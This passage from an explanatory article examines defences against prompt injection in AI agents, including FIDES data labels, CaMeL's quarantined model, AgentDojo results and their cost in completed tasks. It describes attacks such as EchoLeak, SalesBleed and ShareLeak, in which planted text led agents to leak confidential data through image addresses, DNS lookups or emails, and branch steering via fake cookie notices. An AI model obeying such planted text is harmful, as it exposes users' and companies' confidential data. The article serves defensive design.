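The labels also record who may read each piece of data. When an agent combines two sources, only people who could read both may read the result. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to reply to his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. The possible readers of a reply that draws on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. The check works the same way whether the email comes from an attacker or, as here, from a colleague asking a careless question.

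This rule would also have covered EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put confidential data into an image address. Data in an image address on an outside server can become public, and Microsoft suggests that designers treat links to unapproved hosts as public outputs. Confidential data would then fail the check however the attacker had worded the email.

But the check runs only where a designer has put it. EchoLeak's image request went to Microsoft's Teams service, which passed it on, and SalesBleed carried data out of Agentforce in a DNS lookup. If a designer counts Teams as an internal address, or doesn't count the lookup as a message, the data still leaves even though the labels are correct.

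### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their system can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if the same series of tool calls ran on two versions of a company's data that differed only in the confidential part, everything an outsider could see would be identical. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a place where an outsider can read it.

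The property does not cover the sequence of calls the agent makes. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain sum, the supplier learns something about the budget by receiving the email. A stronger property would prevent that too, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent from contacting anyone outside after reading anything confidential. The proof also does not cover side channels, such as response time.

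Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks, none succeeded, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had judged wrongly. They used only one style of attack, so this result is weak evidence on its own. A stronger reason to believe it is that the policy checks don't depend on how the attacker words the injection.

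### The cost in completed tasks

The same tests show what the checks cost when nobody is attacking. The figures are percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The simple average of the four rows falls from 84% to 50% of tasks completed. Part of this loss comes from the model and should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored values, and replacing it with OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

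The rest of the loss comes from the tasks themselves. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. A design that stops untrusted text from choosing actions must refuse these tasks or ask a person. Costa and colleagues count 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as depending on what the agent reads, but only 5% of the office tasks. If AgentDojo's tasks resemble real office work, an office assistant with a good enough model could therefore lose very little.

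Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at comparable task performance. But in 2026 tests, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed only 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem they expect stronger models to reduce. Most of the other failures were harmless tasks that a policy blocked. They didn't run Haiku 4.5 without CaMeL, so the results don't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

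One of their examples shows why a policy blocks harmless tasks. A user wants to send Bob a message, and the agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel. The quarantined model extracts the address, so the software labels it untrusted, and the policy forbids sending messages to untrusted recipients. Blocking the message is right if an attacker has posted a false address for Bob, but if the address is genuine, the user still has to approve the message or type the address.

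### Attacks that remain

The quarantined model still reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence every value it produces. In the email task, the manager could see a false deadline or a phishing link. Quarantining also doesn't prevent the earlier case, in which Copilot gives an employee a false account number from an email. FIDES in its usual configuration does not block this, because no data leaves and no consequential tool runs. Its labels could still help if the interface used them to show the employee that the number came from an outside email.

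Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face a harder version of this problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write out branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice. A web page couldn't add new actions to the plan, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent take a branch written for real ones and click through to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering. They added two kinds of cross-check, but attacks tailored to them beat both.

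Their results also show that the restriction reduces performance in a less orderly setting than AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five plans worked. On the first attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks. A version based on FIDES achieved similar results but consulted the planning model again at every step, so it used about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with about twice as many for CaMeL.

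An attacker can also benefit when an agent fails to do something it should. CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so it can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or passed on". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan for such rules before the agent starts. In a test with seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote themselves, the extension caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

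The protective software can have bugs of its own. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the system for enterprise use, points out that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove that the interpreter leaks no information. Such a leak would be an ordinary software defect that a developer could fix.

### Who has deployed such a design?

Microsoft has come closest, but mainly in tools for programmers. On 20 May 2026 it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who write their own agents. Developers have to switch it on, and Microsoft calls it experimental. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot also has an experimental form of FIDES, which users have to enable in a setting and which doesn't yet cover every tool. Microsoft says GitHub's agentic workflows use a similar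 design for labelling data.

Neither announcement extends the design to Microsoft 365 Copilot or Copilot Studio, where researchers found EchoLeak and ShareLeak. Salesforce's reported fixes for Agentforce are much narrower controls that restrict web addresses and require approval for email.

Fitting the design to an enterprise copilot would take a lot of work, because the software needs a label for every mailbox, file and chat, and a policy for every tool. In Agent Framework, once the planning model has read an untrusted issue report, everything it does for the rest of that run also counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. An employee who keeps one Copilot conversation open all day could soon face an approval request for almost every action. By default, Agent Framework avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, but the agent then has to work from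 the quarantined model's summaries.

### A permanent risk or a removable one?

The argument that models will always be vulnerable to prompt injection is convincing. Attack success rates have fallen a long way, but nothing in the 2026 results suggests an equivalent of the parameterised query, which makes a database treat input as data however it is worded. The risk is also permanent wherever an outsider's text is supposed to decide the result. For example, an agent that pays every invoice it receives can pay a false one, just as a human clerk can.

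Safer designs can still rule out some attacks in this field. In ShareLeak, for example, a comment on a form made an agent email customer records to a stranger. In a design like FIDES, the planning model would never have read the comment, so no wording of it could have added a lookup or chosen a recipient. The form agent would have lost little capability, because its builder knew in advance which steps it needed.

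David C doesn't really disagree with this. He advises developers to rely on safeguards that don't involve a language model, and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on this approach. Companies still have to decide which tasks they are willing to give up or send to a person for approval. These limits would restrict copilots more than narrow agents on low-code platforms, because employees ask copilots for things that nobody planned. Better models help because they are harder to fool within the limits and write better plans. Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planning model had the largest effect on how many tasks their agents completed.

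Defaults may determine how much of this reaches customers, as they did for SQL injection. Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the appliance company's warranty agent used such a tool to read claim forms, the checks would accept a stranger's description of a broken dishwasher as trusted text. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be reversed. On a low-code platform, where many builders don't program, the vendor itself would have to label the standard connections to forms, SharePoint and Outlook.
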